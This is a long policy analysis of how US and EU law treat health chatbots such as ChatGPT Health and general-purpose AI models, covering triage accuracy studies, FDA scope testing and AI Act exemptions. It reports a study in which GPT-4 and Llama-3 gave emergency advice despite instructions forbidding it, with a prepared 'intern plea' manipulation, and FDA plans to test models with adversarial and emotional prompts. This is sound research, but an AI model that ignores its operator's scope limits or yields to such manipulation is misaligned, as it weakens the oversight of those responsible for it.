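At first OpenAI admitted only a small group to ChatGPT Health from a waiting list and excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It planned to open the product to all users within weeks. By late February the product had reached millions of people, according to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The underlying models have probably changed more since then than the product's availability has, because OpenAI has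 released several new ones.

### One conversation under the intended-use test

Suppose a runner with asthma has connected her watch and medical records to ChatGPT Health and asks for a training plan that accounts for her recent sleep and heart rate. Her request falls under general wellness on any reading of the law.

She then asks whether her asthma should change how she trains, and ChatGPT Health suggests a longer warm-up. Her question involves a disease, but the FDA's wellness policy allows some advice on healthy habits for people with chronic conditions, so a general answer probably still qualifies.

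Next she says she has been wheezing since the morning and asks what is wrong. ChatGPT Health replies that, given her history, she is most likely having an asthma flare. This looks a lot like diagnosis, since the answer connects one person's symptoms and records to a named disease. The January guidance does not let a wellness wearable name a disease, even when it advises the user to see a doctor. OpenAI's disclaimer applies equally to this answer and the first, so an official who relied on it would see no change, while one who considered the product's design would notice that OpenAI built it to read medical records.

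Finally, she says that she has used her rescue inhaler four times without relief, and asks whether she needs to go to hospital. ChatGPT Health tells her to see a doctor within a day or two. This is a triage decision, meaning a judgement about how urgently someone needs care. The exclusion for decision-support software does not apply, because the runner is not a health professional. OpenAI's own announcement may also count against it. The company says its work with physicians shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is close to a definition of triage. Courts usually rely on promotional claims like this one as evidence.

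The conversation went from fitness advice to triage in four messages, without any change to the product or the model behind it. Officials can usually list a conventional device's functions before it goes on sale and decide which are medical. Here, the runner's questions determined what the model was used for.

### The argument that ChatGPT Health is a device

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Harvard Law School center, and Alex Peile, a law student at Harvard, base their case on the FDA's power to infer intent from a product's design and known uses. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT medical questions, and some will use ChatGPT Health to avoid the time and expense of seeing a doctor about a cough or a blemish. Martin and Peile argue that if OpenAI has not built in guardrails against this, the omission is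 part of the design, and the intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. A single function with such a use could bring the product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only support a healthy lifestyle.

They also argue that the product is riskier than a website such as WebMD. Because its answers draw on the user's own records, they seem to apply medical knowledge accurately. If it wrongly tells someone who can barely afford a doctor that nothing is the matter, that person has a strong financial reason to believe it.

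The argument is weakest where it infers intention from missing guardrails, because a company can know about a use and fail to prevent it without wanting it. OpenAI's statement about urgency is better evidence of intention, because it concerns what the company set out to build. The argument is also hard to confine to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI's evidence of demand comes from ordinary ChatGPT, which answers the same questions, so an official who accepted the argument would have trouble explaining why the general chatbot was not a device too. Some people would welcome that result. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

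### The argument that it provides information or wellness support

Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices*, published a month before ChatGPT Health launched, opposes regulating mental-health chatbots such as Ash and Wysa as medical devices. These chatbots offer coping skills, mindfulness exercises and help with reframing thoughts, and their makers do not claim to treat any condition. The FDA already regulates apps whose makers market them as treatments, such as Rejoyn. The article argues that a registration fee of $11,423 a year and the paperwork that follows would make cheap support more expensive when there are too few therapists.

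This gives companies a clear line to follow, and the concern about access is reasonable. But the article also praises the chatbot Therabot for reducing depressive symptoms by 51%. A product that does this is treating depression in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever its maker claims. The defence also fits ChatGPT Health less well than it fits Ash, because it rests partly on the claim that wellness chatbots do not tailor medical interventions to the user. ChatGPT Health's purpose is to tailor its answers to a user's records.

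OpenAI could instead argue that ChatGPT Health provides information. A medical encyclopedia also explains what a cholesterol result means, and helping someone prepare for an appointment supports the doctor's work. This argument is persuasive for many of the uses OpenAI advertises, but much less so for the runner's last two questions, in which she asks for a conclusion about her own body and a decision about what to do.

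The text of the regulation probably lets the FDA treat such answers as a device function, but in practice OpenAI's position has prevailed so far. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's purview.

The disclaimer helps OpenAI avoid the duties that come with medical-device status. A superintelligence ban that exempted medicine would make medical status valuable, but OpenAI might not have to give up the disclaimer to get it. If the exemption covered AI "for health" while device law still covered products intended for diagnosis, ChatGPT Health could claim the exemption without being regulated as a device. Lawmakers could close this gap by exempting only products that the FDA has authorised as devices. Whether that would exclude general-purpose models depends on what the FDA examines when it authorises a product.

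### Device-like answers from unregulated models

A developer might try to keep a general-purpose model from being classed as a medical device by instructing it not to act like one. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this on GPT-4 and Llama-3, using the FDA's criteria for software that supports doctors' decisions. They told each model that it was not an authorised device and must not give specific directives, especially in time-critical emergencies. They then asked it about preventive care and, after that, about an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose. They covered five clinical settings and repeated each one five times.

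Both models followed the rules on preventive care, although Llama-3 sometimes began a device-like answer, one that gave a specific diagnosis or treatment, and then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's were device-like. The researchers then added 48 examples of permitted and forbidden advice, quoted from FDA guidance, but the overall rates did not change. They had also prepared a trick, a plea from an intern who didn't know what to do, but in most cases they did not need it.

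The models' legal status depends on intent, so calling their answers "device-like" does not settle it. Both models are old, and newer ones follow instructions better. Obeying the instruction would sometimes have been worse for the patient, since the forbidden answers included telling a bystander to give naloxone for an overdose. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with the aspirin their table lists among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis and opioid overdose. These points do not affect the main finding that models asked about an emergency tended to help, and that written rules about their regulatory status did not reliably stop them.

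### Disclaimers in the answers

OpenAI's disclaimer is in its announcement, but users mostly read ChatGPT's answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) checked whether AI models' answers included disclaimers. They gave 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. For the questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

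The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rates also fell in each of the following years, so the decline looks real. The reported fall for images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, is less reliable. The paper's own results for the four 2025 models average about 10%, not 1.05%, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers fairly often.

Sharma and colleagues also defined a disclaimer narrowly. An answer had to include a statement like "I am an AI" or that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, and a suggestion to see a doctor did not count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted such suggestions and got a very different result. They gave 227 real patient queries to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the user should consult a professional.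 More urgent queries got firmer advice. GPT-4o, one of the four models, graded all the answers, including its own, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate to substantial. But it rated its own answers much like those of Claude and Grok, and the 97% figure is so high that modest grading errors would not change the overall result much.

The two studies are compatible, since models have largely stopped saying they are not doctors but still tell people to see one. Warnings may also depend on the type of input. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers involving images. This difference could matter for ChatGPT Health because its users can upload photos, although none of these studies tested that product.

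### Tests of triage

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health shortly after its launch. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by running each version under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had decided the right level for each scenario beforehand.

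| Right level of care (clear cases) | Correct | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | Sent to a doctor unnecessarily |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | Rare |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | Wrong level of urgency |
| Go to the emergency department | 48.4% | Told to see a doctor within 24–48 hours |

The last row attracted the most attention because it means that ChatGPT Health underestimated the emergency in 33 of 64 responses. Those responses covered only two emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood), and the asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the product made no such errors in 128 responses. The error rate across both sets is about 17%, so the study does not show that ChatGPT Health misses half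 of all emergencies. The product recognised textbook emergencies but failed badly on the asthma attack, where the danger lay in how the attack was developing.

Like the runner, the 36-year-old asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified that carbon dioxide was building up in the blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but gave it little weight, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Given only the symptoms, it underestimated how serious the case was in 15 of 16 responses.

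The safeguard for people in crisis was also inconsistent. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. This is worrying in a product designed to discuss users' laboratory results.

Real users might do better or worse than these scenarios suggest. In normal use ChatGPT Health can hedge, for example by telling someone to go to hospital if the wheezing gets worse, which the test did not allow. But real users also leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, considers real-world triage the decisive test and thinks human clinicians are still better at it (Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

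A newer test was more favourable to OpenAI's general models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) covered 150 responses per model to respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated urgency in 4.7% of all cases and 8% of high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 did so in 22% of high-risk cases. The two tests used different questions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not run their scenarios on ordinary ChatGPT, so it is also unknown whether the health version is safer than the general one.

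### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety testing before sale, as medical devices do. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a 26-question discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to ask the public how such testing might work. The paper is not guidance and does not propose a change in policy. It leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to do what it describes.

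The paper grades the risk of a software function by the activity it performs and the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The table applies the four levels of activity to the runner with asthma.

| Activity | What the software might do for the runner |
|---|---|
| Gives non-directive information | Explains what can cause wheezing |
| Gives information that directs an action | Tells her to go to the emergency department |
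| Takes action under a clinician's supervision | Prepares a prescription for her doctor to approve |
| Acts autonomously | Sends the prescription to a pharmacy itself |

Consequences can matter as much as activity. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, goes through the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high risk, although both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an answer less directive, so the referrals that Reis and colleagues counted would not move a product down the scale. The FDA would also evaluate whole conversations that follow realistic paths, because a chat that begins with information can drift into directing action, as the runner's did.

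The agency is considering an approach modelled on the assessment of doctors. A product would first be tested on a set of benchmarks and then undergo a clinical check, which could range from tests on past cases to a prospective study. One of the ten proposed benchmark elements is whether the product stays within its scope. Testers would try to draw it out of scope with adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations, and a product that refused too much would also fail. The intern's plea in the study by Weissman and colleagues was a small test of this kind.

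Such a test would improve on a statement of purpose, because a company would have to show that its medical product behaves like one. However, the FDA would assess the finished device as patients use it, not the foundation model by itself (a general-purpose model on which other products can run). That makes sense for patient safety, since patients can only be hurt by the product they use, but it makes FDA authorisation poor evidence that the underlying model is narrow. A very capable general model that reliably declined questions outside cardiology could pass the scope test and keep all its other abilities. An exemption limited to authorised devices would therefore still admit general-purpose models, as long as the software around them kept them within scope.

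The FDA proposes letting developers of the underlying models file confidential information with the agency, such as where the training data came from and how the models fail in healthcare. Device makers could refer to this information with permission. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA notes that developers have limited incentive to disclose.

None of this determines which functions are devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold issue that is critical to many developers. The FDA says only that some or all of the generative functions now used in healthcare may fall outside the focus of its oversight. OpenAI could use the FDA's discussion paper to work out how risky the runner's last answer was, but not whether the FDA regards it as a device function. Covington expects formal policy could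 take months or years, since the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

### Comments from industry, doctors and patients

The FDA received more than 500 comments by its October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

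The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and foundation model developers, supports the two-part scale but is concerned about sharp steps between its levels. It warns that if a small difference in how a company describes a device leads to a much heavier burden, "manufacturers may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually. It also asks the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before grading its risk, and not to presume that a product is riskier because patients use it directly.

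The Chamber's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the warning is credible. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. Gradual requirements would only partly solve this. They would reduce the jumps in requirements between kinds of device, but a product that barely meets the definition of a device would still need evidence before sale that a product just outside the definition would not. The disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement concerns this distinction between devices and other products.

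Healthcare providers worry about who is responsible when a product fails. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association called for oversight based on risk. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the emphasis on monitoring products after release and considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health.

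The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for such monitoring. Innolitics strongly supports the idea, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model that will soon change. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will follow through, because the agency has offered similar trades before but been reluctant to make them in practice.

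Courts and state governments are dealing with chatbots that the FDA has not reviewed. According to the law firm Steptoe, Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, which sold AI companions, for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots had posed as licensed psychiatrists. The claim depends on what the chatbots told users, so Pennsylvania could bring it even though the company had never sold them as medical products.

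### UpDoc's cleared product

Unlike OpenAI, the small digital health company UpDoc submitted its product to the FDA. Its app helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients talk to it by voice or text, and a language model handles the conversation. A fixed algorithm, rather than the model, calculates the dose under a treatment plan set by the patient's doctor. The algorithm always gives the same result for the same inputs. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025, in the same category as drug-dose calculators.

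UpDoc's design limits the harm that its language model can do, because a separate and much simpler program makes the narrow medical decision. The model might still misinterpret a blood-sugar reading or explain a dose badly, but a patient cannot persuade it to change the calculation. This is a firmer limit than an instruction to a general model. In ChatGPT Health, one general-purpose model interprets the question, weighs the evidence and decides what to recommend.

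Reports conflict on whether UpDoc's app is the first generative AI device the FDA has authorised. Steptoe says UpDoc calls its app the first FDA-cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients. In September 2026, Grace Davis Jamison, a health department spokesperson, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI.

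They are most likely counting different things. The FDA regulates functions, and UpDoc's app is in the dose-calculator category because of its calculation, which involves no generative AI. MedTech Dive's statement that no device on the market uses the technology "in a regulated way" supports this explanation. If so, the FDA has cleared a product that contains a language model, but has not authorised one whose medical decisions come from a language model. However, Davis Jamison did not explain her count, and Innolitics describes the clearance as covering a narrow language-model function under a clinician's supervision.

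Other generative products are reaching patients or moving towards approval without adding to the official count. Several, including tools that draft radiology reports, have received a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA, which is not permission to sell. The agency has also admitted some to a pilot programme that exempts them from authorisation while they collect data. One of these, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. In 2024 Dexcom added personalised wellness advice from generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

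Steptoe expects the companies that follow UpDoc to let the language model make a little more of the decision with each new product. If the FDA clears each product by comparing it with the last, a category that began with dose calculators could gradually expand to include general-purpose models that choose the dose.

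## The EU AI Act: general-purpose rules and the scientific research exemption

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, classifies general-purpose models by what they can do, but it exempts scientific AI and classifies medical AI by purpose. A company that sells a powerful model to laboratories might therefore be covered by the general-purpose rules and try to claim the scientific exemption. The Act also distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are the finished products people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's models.

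The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the definition of a general-purpose model, the threshold for systemic risk or the two research exemptions.

### How the Act identifies a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model by how general and competent it is, whatever name its developer sells it under. The model must also be usable in many different products. The definition excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before release.

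The Act doesn't specify how general a model has to be to count as general-purpose, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, offered a simple test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The Commission emphasises language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

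The test can wrongly include or exclude a model, in which case the definition in the Act prevails. The guidelines give examples of models trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold.

| What the developer trained the model on or for | Result of the simple test | The Commission's view |
|---|---|---|
| A broad range of text from the internet | General-purpose | Likely general-purpose |
| Transcribing speech | General-purpose, because it produces text | Not general-purpose if it can only transcribe |
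| Generating music from lyrics | General-purpose, because it produces sung words | Not general-purpose if it can only make music |
| Modelling the weather | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose if it can do little else |

AlphaFold would fall outside the definition for the same reason as the weather model. A model that could only write DNA sequences would probably fall outside it too, even though its output might seem to be text. The Commission's narrow examples are all models trained specifically for one kind of task, not general models that their developers have instructed to stick to one subject.

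The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it says it will follow its own interpretation.

### The systemic-risk threshold

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a model has "systemic risk", the developer must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces all these duties from August 2026, with fines if necessary.

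A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training finishes.

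The developer may argue that its model doesn't belong in this class, but must comply while the Commission considers the argument. It has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models or, in exceptional cases, that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Safeguards do not count as such a reason, because the Commission regards them as a way of meeting the obligations for models with systemic risk. A company therefore could not avoid the classification by carefully vetting its customers, as OpenAI does for GPT-Rosalind.

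The standard moves as the leading models improve, so a developer whose model is well behind them might succeed even if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A moving standard makes sense for rules aimed at the most advanced models of the day, but it would work poorly for a superintelligence ban, because a dangerous model is still dangerous after a competitor overtakes it.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

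The Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this interpretation, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI trained from GPT-5.5, would not be a new model. The developer's later training also counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold.

A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Few modifications currently use that much. A company whose modification does exceed the threshold has documentation and copyright duties only for what it changed, but if the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

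These rules can treat identical models differently depending on who trained them. The hypothetical oncology assistant's medical training takes it just past 10²⁵ operations, so the Act presumes systemic risk if one developer did all the training. If a second company had done the medical training, it would have used only 22% of the original computation, too little to become responsible for the model, and the original developer would have stayed below the threshold. The model would then carry no presumption of systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it.

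### The exemption for scientific AI

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that are "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The exemption also covers their output, and it applies to the whole Act, including the systemic-risk rules.

EU laws begin with recitals, which explain the articles and help courts interpret them. Under Recital 25 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research. A later passage, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits the research exemption. AI systems outside the exemption remain subject to the Act even if they may be used for research.

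"Specifically developed" refers to the reason for making the system. ChatGPT does not become exempt when a chemist uses it to analyse an experiment, because OpenAI built it for general use. A developer that adds scientific connectors to a general model can reasonably claim to have developed the finished system for research, but the same claim about the model is weak.

The developer or user must also have "put into service" the system or model for research. Article 3(11) defines this as supplying an AI system to a customer for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. The exemption covers models too, but the definition mentions only systems, so it is unclear when someone puts a model into service if it is not part of a system.

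"Sole purpose" is the strictest condition. A model that a company offers for both research and customer service does not meet it, even if nearly all the customers are scientists. The Act does not specify whose purpose counts. If officials look at the developer's instructions and advertising, as they do to determine intended purpose elsewhere in the Act, a developer could meet the condition by presenting the model as only for research, even if customers used it for other purposes.

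The Act also does not define "scientific research and development". Article 2(6) does not mention universities or nonprofits, so a drug company can argue that its laboratory work qualifies. A court might agree, since drug discovery is scientific by any ordinary standard. Or it might decide that the Act's reference to freedom of science suggests the exemption is meant for less commercial research.

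None of the exemption's conditions limits how capable or general a model can be. The wording seems to cover a very general model that a company trains from scratch and uses only for science. Companies currently have a strong commercial reason not to do this, because they would have to give up every customer outside research. That reason would be weaker if general AI were illegal, because they would have few such customers to lose.

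### The exemption before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Unlike Article 2(6), which is about AI that scientists use as an instrument, Article 2(8) applies whatever the AI is for, so a company building an AI shopping assistant can use it until release. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, such as trying a diagnostic tool on patients in a working clinic.

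This exemption is hard to reconcile with the systemic-risk rules. The Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and that developers must manage its risks throughout. Developers may also have to notify the Commission before training ends. But a developer could argue that Article 2(8) exempts everything before release. The guidelines do not resolve this conflict, which matters a great deal for dangerous models because someone could steal them, or their developer could lose control of them, before release.

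### Example: a research assistant for drug companies

Suppose a company trains a text model on a broad range of material, using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and sells it to European drug companies as a research assistant.

The model is general-purpose under the Commission's test because it generates text and its training used 300 times the threshold amount of computation. The company could avoid this classification only by showing that the model cannot do a wide range of tasks, which is implausible given its broad training material.

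The Act also presumes the model has systemic risk, because it is at three times the threshold. The company could try to rebut this by showing that the model is well behind the most advanced models, but evidence of its customers' good intentions would not help.

The research exemption almost certainly does not apply. The company trained the model on general material and then chose a market for it, so it did not specifically develop the model for science. The sole-purpose condition is also a problem, because drug companies could use a good research assistant to write marketing plans and patent applications. If the company's own sales material mentioned these uses, its claim to the exemption would fail. The table shows what happens when one fact changes.

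| Changed fact | General-purpose rules | Research exemption |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is a drug company that uses the model only in-house | Uncertain | Possible if it trained the model only for research |
| The developer gives the model to universities and does not sell it | Probably apply | Unlikely for a model trained for general use |
| The developer trains the model further on biology | Apply to the same model | Unlikely |
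| Another company trains it further on biology | Still apply to the original developer | Unlikely for the model, possible for the finished system |

In-house use is the hardest case. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Drug discovery is borderline because a company must discover a drug before selling it, but the patients who take the drug never use the model. If the work is not essential in the Commission's sense, the company may not have placed the model on the market.

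The exemption is also most plausible here, since the developer controls how people use the model. But Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that Article 2(6) covers in-house use only if the company trained and deployed the model for scientific research alone. A company that also used its model to answer emails or manage staff would not qualify. One that kept to research might be exempt from every duty in the Act, including cybersecurity, even with a model three times over the systemic-risk threshold.

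Giving the model away would not necessarily take it outside the Act, which covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity" whether or not the customer pays. A company that gives universities free access to promote its other products would probably still be placing the model on the market. A nonprofit consortium might have a better argument that its activity is not commercial. Universities also use AI for teaching and administration, so giving them a general model does not show that its sole purpose is research.

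The developer in this example cannot use the Act's exemption for open-source models, which removes some documentation duties, because it excludes models with systemic risk. The Commission also says that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, so such a licence would help a developer claim the scientific exemption but rule out the open-source one.

Further training on biology changes little if the original developer does it, because the Commission still treats the result as the same model. The developer would also find it hard to claim that it specifically developed this model for science, since most of the training came before the biology. If another company does the further training, it becomes responsible only if it uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a third of the number used to train the original model. If that company cannot find out or estimate the original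 number, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A drug company might also build a laboratory tool on the general model. If the tool were designed only for research, it might be exempt as a system, while the model would still be subject to the general-purpose rules. This would be sensible, because the scientists would avoid paperwork for their own tool and the company with the most control over the model would keep its duties.

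### Medical uses and intended purpose

In EU law, a product's intended purpose determines whether it is a medical device. Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that the Medical Devices Regulation, the main EU law on devices, relies exclusively on the purpose the manufacturer declares. The AI Act similarly defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales materials, promotional statements and technical documents. US officials can also consider a product's design and known uses. In Europe, a disclaimer in the instructions may still fail if the advertising contradicts it, but that comparison still relies on the company's own statements.

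An AI system counts as "high-risk" under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent conformity assessment. Its provider will have to manage risks such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. The Omnibus postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028.

Medical status currently adds to a developer's duties in the EU. If the research assistant's developer advertised it for diagnosing patients, the developer would probably have to certify a high-risk system as well as document a general-purpose model. Companies therefore have a reason, as in the United States, to describe borderline products as wellness tools or sources of information.

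By contrast, Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except when the use is "intended" for medical or safety reasons. A medical purpose can therefore make an otherwise banned technology lawful, as it might under a superintelligence ban. An employer could describe monitoring staff for signs of stress as protecting their health, so the ban's reach depends heavily on how strictly officials interpret "medical".

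The Omnibus added a prohibition that depends less on how a company describes its product. It bans the sale of AI systems intended for making sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans the sale of systems whose design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if they lack adequate safeguards. A company therefore cannot avoid the ban by advertising an image generator for fashion photography. A similar clause could make a medical or scientific exemption much harder to exploit, though officials would have to test what products can do.

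### The proposal to move medical devices

The EU has been debating whether medical devices should stay under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The debate concerns Annex I, a two-part list of product-safety laws. The high-risk requirements will apply directly to products covered by Section A, which include medical devices. Almost none of those requirements apply directly to products covered by Section B, so other EU laws have to supply equivalent ones.

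In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as part of a wider revision of device law. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the change "disruptive" but says it does not amount to deregulation. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* points out that the proposal allows the Commission to write AI requirements for devices later, but that no draft exists. If the Commission never wrote them, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to devices.

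Parliament wanted to make the move sooner, through the Omnibus. Medical Device Network reports that a large majority voted for this on 26 March 2026. Parliament's plan would have moved every law in Section A. A negotiating document from the Council of the EU (2026) calls this a radical change to the Act and records no support for it among national governments.

The two sides reached a deal in May that kept medical devices in Section A. The final vote on the Omnibus in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). Manufacturers still gained something, because the Commission can now limit the Act's requirements where the law for a particular product contains equivalent ones, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that these limits must not lower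 the overall level of protection, and gives the Commission until August 2027 to specify the details.

Machinery did move to Section B, but the Omnibus requires the Commission to write equivalent AI rules for it and have them apply by August 2028. The December proposal for medical devices would allow the Commission to write such rules but not require it to.

Device makers support the move. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already prove that it works clinically and monitor it after sale, so the industry group argues that a second procedure for the AI would add cost but no useful safety check.

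Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposes the change on behalf of patients. The nonprofit, which campaigns on access to medicines, warned before the March vote that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The German Medical Association (2026), which represents doctors, wants lawmakers to either drop the change or copy the AI Act's requirements into device law.

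The organisations that certify products differ in emphasis. The association of German testing companies warned in September against a "sector exit" for medical devices, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Team-NB, which represents certifiers of medical devices, thinks developers would face the same requirements either way, because EU lawmakers would have transferred them into device law. Certifiers earn money from assessments and device makers pay for them, so both have a financial interest.

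MedTech Europe is probably right that some procedures overlap, and the new power to limit duplicate requirements addresses that. But clinical evidence that a device works on average may not reveal bias against a group of patients or unpredictable behaviour in unusual cases. Team-NB's reassurance also depends on someone writing the replacement rules, so the German Medical Association's condition is reasonable.

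The May deal did not end the debate. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the revision of device law to be the main place for settling it, and the proposed revision still contains the move. In September 2026, Trevino wrote in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the opportunity to influence the reform would close in the autumn. In late November, Manis still described both the AI Act and device law as applying to medical AI.

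Even if lawmakers approve the move, the general-purpose rules should continue to apply. The provision on Section B limits how the Act applies to high-risk AI systems and doesn't mention models. A company that supplied a general-purpose model for a medical device would still have to document the model and manage any systemic risk.

### California and New York

Two American state laws avoid most questions of purpose by relying on computation and the size of the company. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of general-purpose "foundation" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no specific exemption for universities, though few if any could afford to train such a model. New York's RAISE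 Act also uses the 10²⁶ threshold. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models, and it excluded accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and replaced the spending test with a revenue test. New York's exemption depends on who the developer is as well as what it is doing, so a company could not claim it by calling its product a research tool. The drug-research assistant in the example, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would be below the threshold in both states.

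## Research whaling: a scientific exemption tested in court

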